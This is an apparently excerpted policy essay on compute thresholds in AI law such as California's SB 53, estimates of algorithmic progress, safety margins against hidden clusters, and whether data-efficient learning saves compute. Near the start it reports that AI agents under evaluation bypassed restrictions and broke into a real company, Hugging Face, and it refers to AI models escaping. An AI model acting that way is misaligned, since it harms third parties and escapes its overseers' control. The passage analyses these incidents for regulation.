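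The legal analysis supports KQED on the main point. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the definition, which New York and Illinois also use. It has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and nobody suffered harm of that kind. The fourth covers deceptive behaviour by a model, but only if the incident meets every part of the test:

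| What the fourth category requires | Arnold and Llerena's assessment |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable. The agents bypassed restrictions, but public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide it |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour | Arguably met. OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company |
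| The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Hardest to meet. There was little financial damage and nobody was hurt |

KQED goes too far in describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower, and Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside it. They find the law uncertain at each step and don't conclude that OpenAI definitely had no duty to report. They object that a company may need to investigate an incident fully before anyone can tell whether it had to be reported.

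The governor's own proposals also support this case. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations in response to recent escapes by AI models. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, but not a lower compute threshold.

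The definition of an incident is therefore the better-supported explanation, and it would have been an obstacle regardless of how much compute the models used. The compute threshold could have been a second obstacle if both models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic can't know other developers' figures. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not, by itself, have required OpenAI to report the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and later asked California to strengthen the law.

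So the incident is poor evidence against measuring compute. But it fits Hooker's complaint that regulators look at single models, since the attack came from many agents running on more than one model. It also happened before the stronger model's release, which supports Sastry and colleagues' case for regulating development as well as sale.

### A cheap filter, if someone keeps it current

Heim and Koessler can accept most of this criticism, because they only want to use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and checking a compute figure takes far less work than testing every model in the world. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that frontier language models have consistently been trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Nesov's guesses about Claude are compatible with this, since Anthropic's strongest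 models may well come from its largest training runs, even though a fixed threshold of 10^26 misses many of its other models.

If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some tests and paperwork, but the tests then show that the model needs no further attention. Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct, because nobody tests models below the threshold. This favours a low threshold, as long as the duties that come with it are light.

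A low threshold also goes out of date. If the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 keeps it effective for about two more years. To keep catching models of the same capability, governments would have to cut the threshold to a third each year, and it would eventually cover training runs that university laboratories can afford and that can't be detected by satellite.

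Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several other risk measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar recommendation to policymakers. A percentile would always pick out the year's largest runs, which is useful for spotting new dangers. But if the largest runs kept growing, the threshold would rise too, and a model with a capability that alarmed regulators one year could fall below it a few years later without being any safer. Hooker's index might catch such a model, but Ball's objection to raising the threshold would fully apply to a percentile used alone, which would miss it.

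California's SB 53 does not adjust its scope automatically. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to change the definitions by regulation, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology will advise on redefining the law's scope, according to the California Legislature's summary, but any change will require new legislation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, then with each year of delay, models that fall outside the law can be three times as efficient.

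Some legislators would rather regulate companies than training runs. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* has no compute threshold. It applies to organisations that spent at least $100 million over the past year, provided that at least $5 million went into a single model. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer and colleagues say that one of California's first choices in carrying out SB 53 is which companies such laws should cover.

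For a developer like Anthropic, a rule based on company size has a clear advantage over one based on training compute. In December 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, which could perform about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at the rate achieved in Llama's training. That is 150 times the California threshold, but most of Anthropic's individual models fell below the threshold. A rule based on company size would cover all of them, however efficient the company's algorithms became. It would not help with a secret project or a small laboratory with a much better method, and those are the cases in which governments most need to know how much compute a dangerous model takes.

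Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring danger directly, but a developer can run them only after building the model. The tests can also be hazardous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack.

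## How fast the compute requirement falls, and for whom

Nobody in this dispute denies that training a model of a given ability takes less compute every year, but the estimates Barnett cites for the yearly fall range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10^23 in a little over six years at the low rate and in 20 months at the high one. Six years may be long enough to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors, but 20 months probably isn't.

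### Progress as whatever compute doesn't explain

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much the growth in training compute should have raised capabilities, compare this with how much capabilities actually rose, and credit better methods with the difference. Economists measure productivity growth in the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines can't account for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the conventional model as

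capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Suppose a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP is as capable as one that would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP with last year's methods. Algorithmic efficiency has then risen fivefold, so reaching that level of capability takes a fifth as much compute.

The best-known historical estimate comes from a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The team assumed that pretraining loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

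loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model and its data become, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, the team let each parameter and each token count for more each year, and found the yearly increase that best fitted the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year.

Ho now trusts that figure less. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× a year and says it relies on the clearly false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any moment, when some have better algorithms and data than others. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

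### From test scores to a yearly rate

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of post-training, so newer estimates use benchmark scores. A benchmark can't distinguish between models that get nearly everything right, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and found the capability and difficulty values that best fitted 1,324 scores.

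They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when a developer scales up compute without changing the recipe, and b is the recipe's quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Measuring k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

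The estimated fall in required compute depends heavily on which model family is used. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. If extra compute adds little capability, as seems to be the case in the Llama 3.1 family, better recipes must explain more of the year's improvement. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs, and across all three families they can't rule out anything from no progress to fiftyfold. Their central estimate therefore depends on twelve models from one company.

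### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. The method involves almost no modelling. Scher took models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored them on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60×.

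The individual lines vary widely, with one falling only twofold a year and another about 30,000-fold. The second begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with what Epoch AI estimates was far less compute, and Scher accepts that nobody had made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which many people regard as wastefully trained, had produced the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

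A comparison of two models from the same Chinese developer also suggests that the compute requirement falls quickly. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better. A tenfold fall in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. But the newer model also reasons at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from inference rather than training.

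Scher's own best guess, taking other research into account, is that the compute requirement falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a model that had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In line with that estimate, Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match the model's score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in 11 months.

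All these figures are for matching a capability that another developer has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A follower knows the goal is achievable, and can train on the leader's outputs and copy its published methods. They are the right figures to use if governments let leading companies keep selling access to ever stronger models. If governments stopped all training above a limit, nobody would have a stronger model to learn from, and the compute needed for capabilities that no model yet had would probably fall more slowly than Scher estimates.

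### Why the answers differ so much

Ho's current best guess is that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This differs from the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, which the earlier estimate left out.

Estimates of how fast the requirement falls also depend on what counts as compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Researchers normally count only the distilled model's own training, so distillation appears in their figures as an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, even though someone still had to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher included them, reasoning that developers will in practice use existing models to build new ones. Scher's choice seems right for an actor trying to copy an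 existing capability.

Several low estimates are similar, but they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, all between threefold and fourfold a year. One is the 2024 estimate from pretraining loss, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress*, is based on the cost of running models rather than training them.

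Ho also doubts that better algorithms could explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, since developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text, and now spend billions of dollars on it. The rest may come from methods that save a lot of compute on large training runs but little on small ones.

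### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of two designs, the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which transformers replaced after 2017. None of the models had more than 30 million parameters.

In experiments that changed one component of a small transformer at a time, most innovations saved less than half of the compute needed to reach the same loss. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

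Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the size of a notable training run in 2023, gives these savings:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
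| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

With Chinchilla, DeepMind found a better balance between model size and training data. That change and the switch to transformers together account for 88% of the total reduction in compute from algorithmic innovations, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total reduction averaged about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, somewhat below the 2024 estimate. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations reduce the compute requirement only about 20-fold. Chips improved about 32-fold in ten years, so a developer working at that scale gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

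The large figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They ran no experiments on data, and they don't cover post-training or anything invented after 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that large developers gain most also needs care, because 10^16 FLOP is a tiny amount of compute, which one H100 performs in 25 seconds. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP, 15 times the training compute at which they calculate the 3,360-fold saving. A developer with a hidden cluster of that size would therefore not count as small in their analysis, even though it is small by today's standards.

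A small developer can benefit from a saving that appears only at scale if it wants to match a model that used to take a large training run. By one estimate, an early transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP using 1/352 of the compute. A single H100 could do that training in about 26 hours.

The training time needed to reproduce an old model is a more direct measure of progress at modest scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is far smaller than a frontier model, so progress has not been confined to the largest runs.

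### What is wrong with the usual model

If savings depend on scale, a single number for algorithmic efficiency is misleading. Cunningham and colleagues say the experiments show conclusively that the conventional formula is wrong, and they offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute

A developer with 10 units of compute and an algorithmic efficiency of 100 has a capability of only 10 × 10, or 100, because its compute limits the efficiency it can use to 10. Raising efficiency to 1,000 therefore changes nothing for this developer, but it doubles the capability of a developer with 200 units, from 20,000 to 40,000. If progress worked this way, capping compute would eventually stop it.

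Past rates are also a poor guide to future ones because they depend on the baseline. Suppose developers invented nothing after mixture-of-experts transformers and only trained larger ones each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developers' efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would not grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A government worried about how far the requirement will fall from today's level needs the comparison with a transformer, and most historical estimates are closer to the comparison with an LSTM.

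Cunningham and colleagues caution that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If compute became scarce, researchers would have a strong incentive to seek methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A cap on compute could therefore weaken the dependence on large scale that makes the cap look effective.

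### Would capping compute slow the research?

Barnett's study of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a compute cap would have to be extremely tight to prevent most such innovations. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival states, which already have enough chips for it.

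The transformer shows how little compute a major discovery can take. All the experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them in 28 hours. Neither cap would have prevented the invention of the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate produced most of the progress up to 2023.

But researchers who invent a method still have to learn whether it works at scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. For example, an influential 2020 rule for balancing parameters and data recommended too little data, partly because the researchers had tested only small models. DeepMind corrected it by testing larger ones. Under a strict compute cap, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

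Counting innovations hides this, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. A cap may also matter more as research takes more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. If that growth continues, the median innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP.

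### How long the safety margin lasts

Suppose governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster of 16, running for a year at the rate achieved in Llama's training, performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If a dangerous model takes 10^26, the safety margin is 500. It lasts for

years = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly fall in the requirement)

That gives 5.7 years at threefold a year, 2.7 at tenfold and 1.5 at sixtyfold. The training run itself would then take another year.

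The calculation makes several assumptions:

- A dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Nobody knows the true figure, and some frontier models already take less than that.
- The actor trains from scratch but knows the best methods in use anywhere. Secrecy would lengthen the margin, and starting from a downloaded model would shorten it.
- The limit is fixed in H100-equivalents, so faster chips don't add to the hidden compute.
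- The rate of progress stays constant, even if AI systems take over more of the research.

Scale-dependent progress would make the margin last longer, because new methods would save less compute on the dangerous model's training run as that run gets smaller. The table shows how many years the margin lasts with and without this effect, for three amounts of hidden compute. The calculation with the effect uses a yearly fall in the requirement that shrinks steadily from its full rate at 10^26 FLOP to 1.5-fold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues take the 1.5-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues' results for small runs, so applying it to a run as large as 2 × 10^23 FLOP probably overstates how much progress slows.

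| Yearly fall at 10^26 FLOP | 16 H100s, same rate at all scales | 16 H100s, scale-dependent | 100 H100s, same rate | 100 H100s, scale-dependent | 1,000 H100s, same rate | 1,000 H100s, scale-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the savings from better algorithms depend on scale, that adds 2.4 to 3.2 years of margin against 16 hidden chips but only about two months against 1,000. A run on 1,000 chips is within a factor of eight of 10^26 FLOP, so it gets nearly the full saving. Against 10,000 hidden chips, there is no margin to begin with. Finding hidden chips therefore matters at least as much as settling whether the savings depend on scale, and governments have more influence over finding chips.

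If a dangerous model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train instead of 10^26, the margins that assume the same rate at all scales would shrink by about 1.1 years if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, six months if it falls tenfold, and four months if it falls sixtyfold.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the most hopeful estimate, that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, the margin against 16 chips would last 13 years. But the estimate leaves out better data, which a hidden developer could use as well as anyone, so the margin would probably last much less time. Ho's guess of tenfold a year, which includes data and post-training, gives roughly three to six years against 16 chips and about one year against 1,000.

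### The measurement that would settle it

The most useful experiment would run complete training recipes from several years, including their data and post-training, at several sizes each. If the 2026 recipe beat the 2023 one by the same factor at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, progress would not depend on scale over that range. If its advantage were much smaller at 10^22, the longer margins in the table would be more believable. Researchers would need to test all the models for the same dangerous skills, since a lower pretraining loss doesn't show how soon a particular skill appears. They would also have to run the recipes with and without distillation, to separate catching up with a stronger model from progress that doesn't need one.

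This comparison would not be expensive by the standards of the field. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, running three recipes at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.3 million, not counting the extra runs needed to tune each one. Getting the recipes is harder because the leading companies keep theirs secret, but those companies could run the comparison themselves and publish only the ratios. Cunningham and colleagues also ask them to disclose the training compute, including post-training, of models released since 2024. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate even the average rate at which the compute requirement falls with much confidence.

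Neither would show how researchers respond to a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by having companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare the teams' discoveries. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute and the same staff, or with twice the staff and the same compute.

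## Whether learning from less data also takes less compute

People often assume that a model that needs less data would also need a smaller training run. In *More learning, less data*, the AI researcher Albert Gu hopes for models that learn more from less, partly because training on huge datasets takes so much time and energy. The rule of thumb for estimating training compute, which multiplies parameters by tokens, seems to support the assumption. If the model stays the same size and processes each token once, a fifth of the data takes a fifth of the compute.

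But developers who are short of data usually make up for it by doing more computation on the text they have. This can easily add more computation than the smaller dataset saves.

### Getting more from the same text

A model that goes through a small dataset many times starts to memorise it. Its predictions keep improving on that text but get worse on new text, which researchers call overfitting. Developers can extract more from a fixed dataset in several ways, most of which cost compute:

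| Method | Why it helps | Training compute, compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the text | One pass leaves many patterns unlearned | 4 times as much for four passes |
| Stronger regularisation | It discourages memorising | Almost no change |
| A larger model | It can represent more patterns | 10 times as much for 10 times the parameters |
| An ensemble | Separately trained models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out | 5 times as much for five models |
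| Synthetic rewriting | New wordings of the same content are harder to memorise | One more pass per rewritten copy, plus the cost of writing it |

The usual form of regularisation is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Weight decay itself adds almost no compute, but it helps mainly by letting developers use larger models and more passes over the data, both of which require more compute.

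Rewriting text with a model can take much less compute than training on the result. A 10-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to read a trillion tokens and write a trillion new ones. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on the new text takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the rewriting adds only 7% to the compute used for training.

### How far repetition goes

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters each. The first trained on 44 billion tokens four times over, and the second trained on 178 billion tokens once. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher. It used a quarter as much data but the same amount of compute, because both models processed the same number of tokens in total.

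Further passes are worth less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as a repeated dataset:

effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Sixteen passes are worth about as much as having 10.5 times as much unique text. Sixty-one passes are worth 15.7 times as much, and more passes can't raise this above 16 times.

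They also looked for the lowest loss they could get from 100 million tokens. Reaching that loss took about 7,000 times as much compute as the most compute-efficient single pass over the same text.

In that formula, repeating data never makes a model worse, although in practice too many passes can. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting that grows faster than the number of repeats and is larger for larger models. With this penalty, the best choice shifts to larger models and fewer passes, the opposite of Muennighoff and colleagues' advice. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, following the older formula meant training a model of 950 million parameters for seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Following the new formula meant training one of 2.2 billion parameters for three passes, which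 gave 17.7, a modest improvement from the same data and compute.

### Training as if compute were free

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard settings, larger models eventually got worse. Raising weight decay to about 30 times its usual value fixed this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The researchers estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best method.

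That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best system they trained, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. If each model made 16 passes, as their rule for ensembles suggests, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The standard recipe, with a 600-million-parameter model and 3.75 times the data, would take 1.1 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming four to eight passes. The ensemble therefore used roughly six to twelve times as much compute to cut the data almost fourfold.

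An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every model in it has to process each request. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distilling eight 300-million-parameter models into one of the same size, which kept 83% of the benefit. But training that model required processing 33.4 billion tokens, ten times as many as for their best ordinary model of the same size, on top of the compute used to train the original eight.

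Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage twice at every step, once intact and once with some words hidden. They estimate that this helps as much as having 1.3 times the data. It also roughly doubles the compute per step, and they state that the method improves data efficiency, not compute efficiency.

The company Q Labs runs a challenge called Slowrun, which fixes the data at 100 million tokens and allows plentiful compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during training, taught each version partly from the one before, and combined their predictions. After 256 passes, the combined model was about 12 times as data-efficient as the challenge's baseline. After 960 passes, the figure had risen only to 12.9.

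*q0* saves compute compared with earlier ensembles. It matched a 256-pass ensemble after about 56 passes, 4.6 times fewer. The compute saving is closer to 3.5-fold, because the previous version of the model also has to process the text whenever it acts as a teacher. But 56 passes is still a lot of computation for so little text, and the best result at 256 passes combined 128 versions of the model.

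### A fifth of the data, six times the compute

The pretraining loss formula that Ho's team used, E + A/N^α + B/D^β for N parameters and D tokens, can also be used to estimate roughly how much extra compute it takes to save data by training a larger model. DeepMind's estimates for Chinchilla were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer chooses N and D to minimise compute for a given loss, the parameter term, A/N^α, is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term, B/D^β.

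If the data term is scaled to 1, the parameter term is 0.82 and the two add up to 1.82. Cutting the data to a fifth raises the data term to 5^0.28, or 1.57. To keep the same loss, the parameter term has to fall from 0.82 to 0.25, which takes about 32 times as many parameters. With 32 times the parameters and a fifth of the data, training takes about 6 times as much compute.

Here is the same calculation for a model with 100 billion parameters, assuming that it starts at the best balance:

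| | Ordinary run | Run with a fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters | 100 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| H100s for nine months | 320 | 2,000 |
| H100s needed to hold the finished model | 3 | 80 |

The second run is easier to see. Unlike the first, it crosses the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it needs six times as many chips. Running the finished model also takes far more hardware, unless the developer distils it into a smaller one.

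The exact increase in compute is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that, with strong weight decay, loss fell much faster as models grew than DeepMind's formula predicts, so the increase might be smaller than the formula implies. In DeepMind's formula, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 8.5. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, rounds this to ten and concludes that current models can't match human sample efficiency just by getting bigger.

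None of this makes a hidden run harder for someone with plenty of text but few chips, who would use the ordinary training method. The safety margin depends on the least compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a method that saves data by using more compute doesn't change that margin.

Large developers are more likely to use such methods. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. A company whose compute grows faster than its data will readily use more compute on each token, so it has no reason to make its runs smaller.

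### What a child's supply of words can teach

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on no more text than a child might hear. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words, and entrants can train on the text at most ten times. But as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, the rules don't limit FLOP, so an entrant can still use more compute by training a larger model.

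*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) covers 31 entries, all with the same data allowance, and reports a strong positive relationship between training compute and average score.

The 2025 results gave more hope of saving both data and compute. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance no longer fully tracked compute, which suggests that some methods brought gains without just using more compute. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words to hide during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track for 2026 that covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

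These are very small experiments. Training a billion-parameter model on ten passes over 100 million words takes roughly 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or under six hours on one H100. A trick that works at that size may not help a model trained with a million times as much compute.

### Where both can fall together

Using better text is the simplest way to save both data and compute. If a developer removes repetitive and badly written pages, and the model learns as much from the remaining fifth, compute also falls fivefold. Better text may already be a large part of why the compute requirement falls, as Epoch AI suspects. But the developer still had to collect the larger dataset first, and may have used other models to filter it.

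Kim and colleagues also report a result in which both data and compute fell. They took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which Meta had already pretrained, and trained it further on mathematical text. One version made a single pass over 73 billion tokens and averaged 39.2% on three maths benchmarks. An ensemble of four models, each trained for four passes over the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.4%. The four models processed 64 billion tokens between them, so compute fell by about 12%, while the data fell to about an eighteenth. Averaging the four models' parameters produced a single model that scored 41.0% and avoided the extra compute needed to run an ensemble.

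However, the comparison favors the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token run updated the model after larger batches of text, as in the original recipe. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone had raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a better-tuned run on the full dataset might have beaten the ensemble. The figures also leave out the pretraining that gave the model most of its abilities.

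The case that learning from less data also saves compute is stronger when models learn by attempting tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are the data, and each attempt takes compute to produce. Dwarkesh Patel writes that a person might do a textbook problem once or twice, while current methods have a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters practises 10,000 tasks, making 1,000 attempts at each and writing 100,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of a trillion tokens. Writing the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10^23. About 85 H100s could do both in nine months. If a better learning method needed only ten attempts per task, a single H100 could do the work in under eight months. The saving would disappear if that method used a hundred times as much compute per attempt. In either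 case, the model would still need its pretraining.

Some tasks can't be attempted thousands of times. A biology experiment can take weeks, and nobody can run the same company a thousand times to see which strategy works. A sample-efficient learner could pick up skills from such tasks that present methods might not learn with any amount of compute. Data is also scarce for newly invented techniques. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that AI systems doing AI research will rely at first on the large amount of existing writing about transformers, but will have nothing comparable for the methods they discover themselves. They could generate millions of practice examples instead, but that would slow them down.

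Dwarkesh Patel doubts that companies need models that learn from less data to make money. They can train a skill very wastefully and still profit, because the finished model uses it in billions of sessions. A small secret project can't spread its costs over that much use, so it would gain more from a model that needed less data and less compute to learn.

### Researchers looking for a new kind of learner

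Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that current models generalise much worse than people and that testing new ideas about this doesn't require the largest clusters.

His company has kept its methods secret. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it had $7 billion in funding and might be about to unveil its first product. Outsiders had no model to test then, so they couldn't tell whether the company's approach saved data, compute, both or neither. A month earlier, the company had gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This is weak evidence that it expects to need a lot of compute, though it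 may want the chips for experiments or for serving customers.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview hosted by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is too complex for any simulator to capture and call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton also says that the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones is "totally curable". If they succeed, the system would keep learning for as long as it was in use, so there might be no finished training run to compare with a legal threshold. This would not necessarily mean that the system used less compute in total.

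Diffusion language models show why claims about new learners need careful checking. These models learn to restore randomly hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) presents them as better when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage at 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When they gave both models much stronger weight decay, the loss was 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor settings for the ordinary model.

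### What would show that the two move together

A convincing test would compare the new learner with the ordinary training run that reaches the same skill using the least compute, with no limit on how much fresh text the ordinary run can use. Most of the experiments above hold data fixed for both, so they can't show whether learning from less data also takes less compute.

If the baseline makes one pass with a model of the same size, it needs 1.2 billion tokens and about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or nine hours on one H100, to match the 12-fold result on Slowrun. *q0* reaches that result with 100 million tokens but needs more than a week on the same chip. A learner that reached it with 100 million tokens in under nine hours would save both data and compute. Its totals would have to include any teacher models, rewritten text and discarded attempts, and the finished system should not need much more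 compute to run than the baseline.

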